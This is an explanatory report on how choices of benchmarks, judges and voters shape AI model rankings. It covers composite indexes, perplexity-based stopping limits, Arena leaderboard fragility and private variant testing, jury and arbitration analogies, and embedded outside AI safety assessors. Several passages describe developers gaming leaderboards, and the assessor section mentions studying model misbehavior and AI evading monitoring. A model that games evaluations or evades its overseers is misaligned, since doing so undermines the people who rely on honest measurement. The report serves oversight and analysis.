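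More recent work on task selection mostly aims to save money, because testing AI agents on long tasks is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks that preserves the full benchmark's ranking. It measured success with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Random selections preserved the ranking well on average, but on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, the worst one produced a ranking with a correlation of −0.19 with the full ranking. A chair could draw many random selections, publish the one she liked best, and truthfully describe it as random.

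Choosing tasks of medium difficulty worked better. Its lowest correlation was 0.56, also on SciCode, which had few such tasks. Tasks that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, do little to separate the models, so leaving them out loses little information.

Other researchers calculate which tasks or metrics to keep. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) selects datasets to preserve the ranking from a larger collection. *Metritocracy* (2025) uses the theory of electing committees. If a large enough group of metrics all place a model near the top, the smaller selection has to represent that group. These methods make it harder to shorten a benchmark in one model's favor, but they take the full collection as the standard. A short version faithful to a collection of ten coding tasks and one law task will also emphasize coding.

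### The Artificial Analysis index

Composite indexes combine many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25 percent:

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | long business projects | 15% |
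| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | reasoning over professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work in a computer terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | physics reasoning | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge (10%) and not guessing (5%) | 15% |
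| | HLE-Diamond | difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

A model's total score can hide very uneven results across categories. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for 40 percent and the other categories for 20 percent each, the total would be 29.0. If science counted for 40 percent instead, it would be 23.4.

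The list changes often. Of the ten evaluations in the January 2026 version, only AA-Omniscience was still there under its own name in October, in an updated form. New versions or related evaluations had replaced Terminal-Bench, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, and the other six were gone. The weight of the category for AI agents also rose from 25 to 34 percent in June, and its successor, knowledge work, was back at 25 percent in October.

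Artificial Analysis has a good reason to make such changes. VentureBeat reported that leading models had become so good at older tests that the tests could no longer separate them. A test on which every model scores 95 percent has almost no effect on the ranking, whatever its official weight, so keeping it would leave the other tests to determine almost the whole ranking. Artificial Analysis therefore has to keep choosing which tests to include, and its choices could favor some models even if it doesn't intend them to.

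The January change lowered GPT-5.2's score by 22 points and broke its tie with Gemini 3 Pro for first place. It replaced three tests, of broad knowledge, programming and competition mathematics, with tests of professional work, factual reliability and physics. Shortly before, according to Aigazine, the two models had shared the lead with 73 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 70. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led alone on the new version with 51.

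Changing the graders in August had less effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that checked answers on three evaluations, updated the data for another, and described the rankings afterwards as "largely consistent". The version history records each change to the tasks and weights but not the rankings before and after, so it doesn't show how often a new task list has changed the order.

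Artificial Analysis does limit the effect of new entrants on its index. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs and would normally shift as new models joined. For the index, the firm freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so later entrants cannot change it. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, which turns a rating of 1,000 into 25 percent. The evaluation still depends on the choice of judges, because a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grades the work, with one member deciding each check.

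### Letting the data set the weights

According to *Included benchmarks* by the research organization Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including SuperGLUE. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14.

Few models have taken all of these tests, so a simple average would partly measure which tests each model took. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark, so that

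expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, a model that scores 80 percent on a benchmark with difficulty 130 and slope 0.1 has a capability of about 144. On a benchmark with the same slope but difficulty 150, the same model should score 35 percent. In a simple average of ten benchmarks, replacing the first benchmark with the second would lower the model's average by 4.5 points, but its estimated capability would stay at 144.

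Benchmarks with steep slopes automatically get the most weight for models near their level of difficulty, because small differences in capability produce large differences in score there. A model's score rises from 20 to 80 percent over about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

This handles differences in difficulty well, but it assumes a single number can describe a model's capability. X and Y in the five-task example are good at different things, and adjusting for difficulty doesn't change that. If Epoch added ten benchmarks resembling task 1, the estimated capability would depend more on what X does well. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialized models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field.

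Independence fails here as well, because Epoch estimates all the values together. A new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated slope, and with it the scores of models that have taken no new tests. Epoch expects these changes to be slight. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version of its statistical model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. These estimates help readers recognize a close result, but they cover only the uncertainty in a model's score given the listed benchmarks, not the effect of choosing different benchmarks.

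Developers also have some control, because they can report only their best results. Epoch counters this by using its own tests and independent leaderboards that publish results regardless of how well a model does. At the index's launch, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also announced plans to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, so that anyone who disagreed with the selection could see the effect of changing it.

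### Which measure would decide who must stop?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a choice of measure with larger consequences than a ranking. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

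The usual figure is the *pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better, and developers measure it before later stages of training. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

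The position of a limit would matter a great deal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A common limit also requires companies to measure loss in the same way. Each company measures it on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable. Even on the same text, the result depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the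 other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second developer would have to stop. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this would be easy. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference in token counts.

Perplexity also leaves out some gains in capability, which is a harder problem. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its loss curve. Kaplan objected that loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards them for good results. Developers could also shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit on loss could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more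 dangerous.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models. The last two columns of this table apply invented limits to them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Stopped by a limit at a loss of 0.89? | Stopped by a limit at an index of 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | no | no |
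| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | no | yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | no | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | yes | no |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, and a limit on the index would have done the reverse. A developer that relies mainly on pretraining would be better off with a limit on the index, and one that relies on reinforcement learning with a limit on loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave similarly, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a cap led companies to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

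The choice of benchmarks can also bias the index. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's version as drawing on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A company that chose the benchmarks for a binding index could influence when its competitors had to stop. Perplexity is harder to influence this way because it needs only a text and a rule for counting, though someone still has to choose the text.

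In voting terms, a limit based on one measure makes that measure a dictator, because it alone decides the result. The results are always consistent, but they depend on who selected the measure. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, but developers would have to agree on how to combine them. If crossing any one limit is enough to stop a model, the two limits in the table stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, and adding measures can stop more models but never fewer. If a model has to cross every limit, the two limits stop none of the four models, and a developer that wanted to keep going could ask for more measures to make a stop less likely.

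## Can a few votes or entrants change the top of a public leaderboard?

Some leaderboards rank models by public vote instead of by benchmark tasks. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors write their own prompts and can also declare a tie or reject both answers. The platform chooses which two models compete and reveals their names only after the vote.

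Here the visitors are the judges, and the questions on the agenda are again which model in each pair is better. Each vote answers only one of these questions, so Arena has to combine votes on different pairs into one ranking.

### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model *i* a strength *θ*ᵢ and assumes that

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ))).

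A computer finds the model strengths that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through their common opponents.

Arena displays the strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th 58 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.32 in *θ*, or 56 points. That gap has since narrowed. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points in the first week of September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 and the 20th model with 1,482. At these ratings, the leader would beat the runner-up 50.3 percent of the time and the 20th model 53.6 percent.

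Because each model has a single strength, the ranking is always consistent. But it violates independence, since the order of two models can change because of votes about a third.

### What Arena and the developers choose

| Choice | Who makes it | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose votes count | Arena | adding or deleting judges |
| Which prompts count, and in which category | Arena | adding or deleting judges, because each vote belongs to a prompt |
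| Which models enter or leave | developers and Arena | adding or deleting questions |
| How often each model appears | Arena | assigning judges to questions, as when a chair groups judges |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many such decisions. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limit on repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes. It also tightened its filter for conversations in which users try to identify a model. Two months later it began to exclude people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

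Most of these choices have an obvious justification, but they can still affect who comes first. A ranking is *fragile* if a lead is so small that a slight change in the votes can reverse it. It is *biased* if somebody's choices systematically favor certain entrants. Collecting more votes helps settle a close contest but does not remove a bias that also affects the new votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

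Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, measured fragility by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Calculate the ratings from all the votes, and start with the models closest to the leader.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two models, including votes about other opponents.
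3. Remove the votes that contribute most, then recalculate the ratings exactly.

The last step confirms that the order really changes, although the method may miss an even smaller set. The researchers applied it to votes on chatbots and to two sports:

| Dataset | Judges | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
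| Chatbot Arena | language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench | language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtakes GPT-4-0125-preview. Such upsets have a large effect because each vote pulls on a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability of winning. If a model should win 95 percent of the time, a loss pulls its rating down with a force of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

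This is the problem of deleting judges, solved by someone who can see every vote before choosing which to delete. Random deletions change the leader much less often. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100.

They suggest that MT-bench's rankings are harder to change because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, which makes a near tie at the top less likely. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

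Newer audits also find that the danger is mainly in close contests. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) examined about 1.7 million Arena votes and found that the order of some well-separated pairs can withstand about 2,000 forged votes, but it could give no such guarantee for the closest pairs. Other researchers have shown that vote-rigging can change rankings.

### What the intervals show about a close race

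Arena publishes a *confidence interval* around each rating, which estimates how much the rating would vary if Arena collected another random sample of similar votes. In September 2026 the intervals were ±5 points for the leader and ±4 for the runner-up. The leader was ahead by 2 points, so the votes were not enough to establish which was better.

A model can also receive an interval-based rank, which is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. Under this method, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 Chatbot Arena votes instead of two to change the group in first place. On Search Arena, however, changing the group took 25 removals, while replacing the leader took 61, because the group changes when any model joins or leaves it.

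Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured how many vote changes it takes to put the lower of two neighboring models ahead with no overlap between their intervals, a stricter test than reversing the scores alone. It took about 13 times as many changes on average. Around 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, it took 19 deletions instead of two.

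Confidence intervals therefore help show which races are close, but they describe random variation, so they don't measure how much a chair could change the ranking by deleting the few votes that affect it most.

### Entering several versions

Ranking models by noisy scores rewards luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this happens even when the list of models is fixed and each model takes the same test once. The ranking becomes biased when some developers get more chances at a lucky score.

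Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena gave a few large companies this advantage. They combined records of about two million comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, while Google had tested ten. Developers did not have to publish every result. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified anonymous models partly by asking the models who had made them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

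The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in its main text, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

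These estimates imply very different spreads in the variants' ratings. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants therefore requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while Arena's figure implies about 5. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points in a rating based on 3,000 votes between equal models, so Arena's estimate is consistent with variants of nearly the same quality. The larger gain in the simulation would require variants that differ in quality or have received few votes.

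A developer that tests many variants can gain partly from luck and partly from finding a variant that voters really prefer. New votes remove only the gain from luck. The rest is a legitimate improvement, but it is unfair if only some developers can search for such variants. Arena denies that the search is limited to some developers and says that every developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows.

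Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still gains four places in a list sorted by score.

The interval around a published score does not account for this selection. If a developer tested 27 identical variants independently, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one variant's 95 percent interval lay entirely above their shared true rating (1 − 0.975²⁷).

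Developers can get a similar benefit by entering copies openly. Suppose ten developers have equally good models, so each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36 percent. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that adding one copy could raise a model's best position by seven places or more. They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it, so a lucky copy would help only if the developer had picked it beforehand. Developers might have reason to misreport their order, for example to protect a model that could win a separate leaderboard for open models.

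### Arena's rules after Llama 4

One of Meta's entries also differed from the model it released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with expressive answers full of emojis, a style the public version lacked. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's response that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference.

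Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that lists a model before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It had originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models at once.

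Developers may still test several variants and withdraw unreleased ones. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and setting a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time. The current rules include neither measure, so readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that a score may be lucky, but not how many variants the developer tested before the release.

### How often models appear, and when they leave

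Arena also decides how many votes each model can receive. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while the startup Reka's highest rate was 3.3 percent. Overall, proprietary models received 61.4 percent of the data and open models 38.6 percent. An earlier version of the paper put the open share at 8.8 percent, which Arena corrected to 40.9 percent by including models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licenses are more restrictive.

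Extra appearances make a rating more precise but don't automatically raise it. The larger advantage may be the data, because developers can train on visitors' prompts. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, it had a win rate of 49.9 percent on the ArenaHard test, compared with 23.5 percent without Arena data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model judge, so the result does not measure the effect on human votes.

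Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned extra appearances for new and leading models. The current version drops that example but still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

Removing models can change the order of those that remain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2 percent of votes involving it. This changed the ranks of 28 models by up to ten places. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The practice affected 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of open ones.

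A retired model's rating depends on old prompts, so the model cannot benefit if visitors later ask more questions in languages or subjects that suit it. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to frequent match-ups. The weighting corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but a model that no longer appears still gets no votes on new prompts.

In October 2026, Arena raised 200 million dollars at a valuation of 3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a financial reason to please them but also a reason to protect its reputation as a neutral judge.

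Intervals can't reveal bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. The extra votes narrowed the intervals, but Arena found that they favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added corrections for both effects. Without them, more of these votes would have narrowed the intervals around distorted ratings.

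## When is choosing the judges or the questions an abuse?

Somebody has to choose the judges and the questions, so a choice isn't wrong merely because another one would have produced a different verdict. Arena can't rank models without deciding whose votes to count, and a court can't try Don without assigning judges to his case. Baumeister and colleagues note that keeping children from voting is a form of control, and a reasonable one, while excluding voters by race or gender is an abuse.

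One could decide whether a choice of judges or questions is an abuse by looking at the chooser's intention, how far the result departs from some baseline, the reasons the chooser gives, or whether the people affected could have accepted the selection rule in advance. These tests often give conflicting results.

### What the chooser intends

Zoe clearly fails the first test, because she wants Don acquitted whatever he did. But on a strict reading, almost everyone who appoints an arbitrator fails it too. Under the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, when a tribunal has three members, each party normally appoints one, and those two choose the third, who presides. Baumeister and colleagues note that a party may hope to appoint someone sympathetic. Few people would call this cheating, since the other side has the same right.

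Abuse is harder to identify in politics. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker describes how people win by changing the situation in which others choose, without persuading anyone. In one of his examples, Abraham Lincoln asked Stephen Douglas, during their 1858 debate at Freeport, Illinois, whether the settlers of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery. Answering yes would hurt Douglas in the South, and answering no would hurt him in Illinois. Lincoln was trying to win, but voters also had good reason to want an answer.

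Intention affects how much blame a chair deserves, but it is hard to observe, and a chair with no favorite outcome can still pick a badly biased panel.

### Departure from which baseline?

The formal theory measures control against the original panel. But Zoe assigns the judges, so she also chose Alyson, Bill and Cadi. If she had seated Elena and George with them from the start, there would have been no original verdict to overturn.

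Alon and colleagues treat the question-by-question result as the true one when they study bundling. There is a good argument for this if the questions are unconnected and equally important, because separate majority votes then agree with as many individual answers as possible. In the Ostrogorski example, rejecting all three questions matches nine of the judges' 15 answers, and accepting them matches six. Yet three of the five judges agree with two of the three answers in the bundled outcome and with only one in the question-by-question result. If they care equally about each question, a majority prefers the bundled outcome, even though it is classed as the result of an attack.

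The argument fails when people's preferred answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Suppose one voter wants a new hospital but no bridge, a second wants a bridge but no hospital, and a third wants both. In separate votes, both projects pass two to one, even though the first two voters would rather build nothing than pay for both. They could have rejected the package in a single vote on whether to build both or neither.

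Sometimes no procedure is the obvious baseline. Riker retells a case from the letters of Pliny the Younger, in which the Roman Senate had to decide the fate of a dead consul's freedmen. The largest group of senators, though not a majority, wanted acquittal, and the rest wanted banishment or execution. If the Senate had voted first on whether to punish the men at all, those two groups would have outvoted Pliny, who favored acquittal. He therefore had the Senate choose among all three options at once. The leader of the group that favored execution then switched to banishment, which won.

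### Is a balanced panel the right standard?

The family-balanced panel that Awuni and colleagues used as their standard is correct by definition, because their equation calculates each family's strength from its average support among the panel's four judges. If all four judges overrate long answers, the balanced panel does too, and the comparison will not reveal this bias.

Balance can also reduce accuracy when some families judge better than others. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, and they err independently, their majority is right only 79 percent of the time.

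Whether a choice of judges is acceptable depends on what the panel is for. List and Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), assess an organization's design by whether it helps the group reach true judgments, gives members reason to be truthful, and leaves them in control of matters that are properly their own. Citizens have a claim to an equal vote even if some of them judge better than others, but model families have no such claim, so the case for giving each family a seat depends on whether doing so cancels out favoritism. An evaluator can often deal with favoritism more directly by excluding judges related to either contestant and choosing among the rest by their accuracy on trusted cases. If there are no trusted cases, giving each family a seat is a sensible fallback.

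### Drawing lots

Random selection takes the choice away from the chair, but the verdict still depends on which judges are drawn. Suppose the court drew three of the six judges in Don's story at random. Under the premise-based procedure, all six judges sitting together would acquit him because they tie on the question about the money, but eight of the 20 possible panels of three would convict him. Don would therefore have a 40 percent chance of being convicted.

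This protection disappears if she can repeat the draw. With three draws, her chance of at least one panel that acquits is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. She could also fill the pool with judges like Elena. When the judges are models, a developer could enlarge its share of the pool by releasing more versions, so drawing model families first and then one model from each would be safer. If running every qualified model is cheap, an evaluator has little reason to draw lots.

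### Reasons, and who checks them

American jury selection combines a lottery with deletions by both sides. A federal statute gives litigants the right to juries "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". The judge or the lawyers then question the candidates. A lawyer can have any number of them removed *for cause* by persuading the judge that they can't be impartial. Each side also has a limited number of *peremptory* strikes, which normally need no explanation. In most federal felony trials, the prosecution has six and the defense ten.

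Baumeister and colleagues defend peremptory strikes as a way to remove jurors whose bias a lawyer suspects but can't prove. They add that lawyers can abuse these strikes, and can use the questioning to prepare jurors for later arguments.

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had struck all four Black candidates, and an all-white jury convicted a Black defendant, James Batson. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids prosecutors to strike jurors because of their race. It set out a procedure in three steps:

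1. The defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination.
2. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race.
3. The trial judge decides whether the defendant has proved purposeful discrimination.

The Court later applied the same limit to defense lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

A lawyer can still invent a reason. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a juror for his long, unkempt hair and his beard, and the Court held that a reason needn't even be plausible to pass the second step. Comparing many decisions can expose a pretext. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Court noted that over six trials of one man, the state had struck 41 of the 42 Black candidates it could have struck. Before the sixth trial, the prosecution asked a total of 145 questions to the five Black candidates it struck and 12 to the 11 white people who joined the jury. An evaluator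 who keeps finding faults only in judges that rate the evaluator's own model poorly would show a similar pattern.

Arbitration rules also require reasons for removing a judge. Under the UNCITRAL rules, a party can challenge an arbitrator only if there are "justifiable doubts" about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence, and it can't challenge its own appointee for something it knew at the time of the appointment. In disputes between investors and states under the ICSID Convention, the other arbitrators normally decide the challenge. Baumeister and colleagues report that parties sometimes use challenges as "guerrilla tactics" to delay a case or avoid an unfavorable arbitrator, which is a good reason to have someone other than the challenging party decide.

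### A rule that everyone could accept beforehand

The remaining test is whether each side would accept the selection rule before knowing how the judges would vote. Of the tests, this one works best for the hard cases. Both parties can accept a rule that gives each of them one arbitrator, and both candidates in a debate can accept that either may raise any question. A defendant and a prosecutor might also both let a chief judge assign the panel, since someone has to, but they wouldn't both let her add judges after she had learned the judges' opinions.

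Consent means little when there is no real alternative, as when a consumer accepts an arbitration clause because every seller has one. An acceptable rule may also leave the chair some discretion, and she must still give reasons for how she uses it that somebody else can check. Finally, the people with the most at stake may have no part in the agreement, which is the main difficulty with outside assessment of AI companies.

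### When the assessed company chooses its assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work with that access and would publish its results. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it compares the team to the resident examiners who work inside banks.

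OpenAI chose the assessors and also helped set their agenda. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI first published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named four organizations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research published its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

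| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months | staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | limited to agreed areas | agreed material; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Company's power over the report | can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls in them | can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | can request redactions; bars results about internal-only models |
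| What the assessor may disclose | whether redactions affected its findings | how redactions limit its conclusions | which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Each of OpenAI's assessors has its own assignment, much as a chair can divide judges into groups that each decide one premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to study misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Specialists may well do better work this way. But OpenAI agreed to the boundaries between the assignments, and the assessors may all miss a problem that falls outside every assignment.

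The best evidence for these arrangements is that chosen assessors have publicly criticized the companies. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found the company's evidence inadequate and caught a missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if an assessor rejected a company's conclusion.

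METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and declined to give the committee the full report.

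That is a legitimate kind of reason, but the company that gives it also decides whether it applies. Transluce has somewhat more protection because it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings. The committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, so it is less independent than a trial judge who rules on a lawyer's strikes.

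Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on assessors' private judgment at all while the science of AI risk is so young. Accountants have settled standards for checking a company's books, but there are none for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. On this view, publishing the evidence would help more than making the assessor more independent.

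Others doubt the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has a small staff, some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. At OpenAI the dispute is mostly about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might keep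 Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. OpenAI's program is a voluntary advance over having no assessors inside the company, but it falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz makes both points. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

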